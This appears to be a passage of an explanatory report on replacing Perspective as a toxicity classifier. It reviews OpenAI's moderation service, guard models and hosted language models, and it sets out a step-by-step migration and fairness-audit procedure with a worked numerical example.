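**OpenAI's moderation service** has no category for rudeness or swearing. The nearest is harassment, which OpenAI defines as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". The definition leaves open what counts as harassing. Harassment also covers hatred of groups without legal protection, such as chess players. The scores represent the model's confidence, so, like Perspective's, they don't measure severity.

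OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists a version of the model dated 26 September 2024 that users can request by name, so Hartmann and colleagues are too harsh when they object that the service has only one name, "latest", behind which the model can change. Their objection does apply to anyone who uses "latest". OpenAI warns in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies based on the scores may need recalibrating. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current model, built on GPT-4o, so earlier tests of the service describe a different classifier.

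OpenAI's own test results, in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), are old too, dating from September 2024. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, was 0.83 for harassment, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for harassment that includes threats. The last figure is worrying because threats are among the worst things a moderator can miss, but the three figures don't show how much harder threats are to detect. This measure falls when a category is rare, even if the classifier ranks texts just as well.

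### Independent tests of the new systems

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models, with Perspective for comparison, on 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had judged whether each post used the word in a reclaimed or a hostile sense. The systems agreed poorly with the majority of these raters. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, kappa was below 0 for nearly every system.

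About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o, after the researchers added definitions to its prompt, and OpenAI's moderation service did better. It is unclear what the researchers tested as the moderation service, because the paper describes written explanations from it, while OpenAI says it returns only flags and scores.

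The test was also harder for the systems than for the raters, who were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. A classifier given only the post lacks this information. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from missing information, which a site could supply if it knew which groups its users belonged to.

Overall, guard models did no better than general ones. WildGuard, which was built for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Llama Guard 3 put most posts in its hate category, whether the use was reclaimed or hostile. ShieldGemma returns the probability that a text violates its written policy. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

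That gain came mostly from flagging fewer posts overall. The average violation probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for hostile ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform shift, although the drop was larger for reclaimed posts. A site that adopted the new policy would also let more real abuse through.

The effect of a policy also depends on the model. Adding definitions brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 into closer agreement with the raters, but most of the answers it changed in Llama 3 got worse. Xu and colleagues trained image classifiers on a community's written list of harms and found that adding or removing a harm afterwards disrupted the results, so revising the list may require retraining. After a change to either the model or the policy, the combination needs to be tested again. The same applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that reads a developer's policy.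 Chance and Chang did not test it.

**General language models** are the most flexible judges, but the hosted ones are the hardest to keep unchanged. According to Google's log of changes to its Gemini service, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. By 8 October it had withdrawn the model and was automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher who specified Gemini 3.7 Flash in September would have got answers from a different model in November. In July Google had also deprecated the temperature setting, which researchers often set to zero to make a model's answers more repeatable.

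Requests for other retired models typically return an error, according to Google's *Model versions*. For research, this is better than silent rerouting to another model, because the error interrupts the study.

A large model can also miss many toxic conversations. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, ran Nemotron-3-Super, with 120 billion weights, on 898 conversations between software developers that people had already labelled. It recognised all 696 harmless conversations but only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Developers often express hostility through condescension or dismissal, which is easy to mistake for technical criticism.

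Rahman and colleagues also tested whether a second model could be used to find the first one's mistakes. They gave two smaller models, Ministral and Qwen, the same prompt. The models disagreed on 87 conversations, but by the paper's figures these included only about 4 of Ministral's 78 errors. Since each answer was either yes or no, Qwen must have made the rest too, so checking only the disagreements would have missed nearly all of Ministral's mistakes. By contrast, scores for features such as escalation and subtle criticism caught 69% of the errors while sending 9% of the conversations to human reviewers.

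### A replacement procedure

A site that leaves Perspective should do the first two steps before the service closes. The others can wait.

1. Write down how the old score works in practice, including the attribute, the threshold, what happens above it and how the software cuts long texts. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective read only the first 501 characters of each text. A replacement that reads to the end may flag a long comment for an insult in its last line, and the site should know that this is a real difference and not an error.
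2. Draw a random sample of recent comments, score it with both classifiers on the same day and store the texts, scores, versions, prompts and dates. Add extra comments from groups that are too small to show up in a random sample.
3. Have people rate the comments without seeing either score. Include some that both classifiers flag and some that neither does, because two classifiers can share their mistakes.
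4. Choose the new threshold from these ratings and the costs of each kind of error, not by copying the old number. Setting it so that the new classifier flags the same share of comments keeps the moderators' workload steady, but says nothing about whether they get the right comments.
5. Compare false positives and misses for each group and language, as in any audit.
6. Repeat the outcome check, since evidence that the old score tracked harm doesn't carry over to the new one.
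7. Keep the sample as a control set and rescore it regularly. Collect new ratings as well, to catch new slang.

A researcher with a ten-year series of scores can't join the old figures to the new ones by multiplying them by a constant, because scores can change in opposite directions. Pozzobon and colleagues found that some fell by 0.86 and others rose by 0.68. If the texts still exist, the researcher should rescore them all with one fixed version. If they don't, it is more honest to publish two separate series with a visible break.

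### The same share, different comments

Suppose a site tries both classifiers on 10,000 comments. The old one flags 500, and the site sets the new one's threshold so that it also flags 500. The two agree on 96% of the comments, so the swap looks safe. People then rate all 700 comments that at least one classifier flagged, and a random 1,000 of the rest.

| Flagged by | Comments | Toxic according to people | Estimated toxic comments |
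| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 300 | 90% | 270 |
| Old classifier only | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| New classifier only | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| Neither | 9,300 | 1% | 93 |

The old classifier catches 330 of about 563 toxic comments, or 59%, and 66% of its flags are correct. The new one catches 410, or 73%, and 82% of its flags are correct. The high agreement between the two classifiers comes almost entirely from the 9,300 comments that neither flagged.

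The estimate for those comments is uncertain, because ten toxic comments in a sample of 1,000 are compatible with about 50 to 170 in the whole group. Both classifiers miss all the toxic comments in this group, so the uncertainty doesn't change which one is better, but the new classifier could be catching anywhere from 64% to 79% of toxic comments overall.

Based on the results so far, the site should switch. But the new classifier wrongly flags 40 of the 400 or so harmless comments in African American English, while the old one flagged 20. The false positive rate for this group doubled from 5% to 10%, even though the rate for all harmless comments fell from 1.8% to 1.0%. The site shouldn't rely on the lower overall rate to make up for these extra mistakes. It could send these comments to a moderator instead of hiding them automatically, or look for a classifier that makes fewer such mistakes.

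An outcome check can use only the 400 comments on which the classifiers disagree, since the switch changes nothing for the other 9,600. For each of these comments, the site picks one classifier at random, follows its decision, and records whether the person the comment addresses is still active two months later. A check like the gardening forum's requires 3,800 people per group. At 400 disagreements per 10,000 comments, the site needs about 190,000 comments to fill two groups of that size. A site that has lost Perspective can't run this comparison, but it can hide a random half of the comments the new classifier flags and see whether more of the people they address stay than in the other half.
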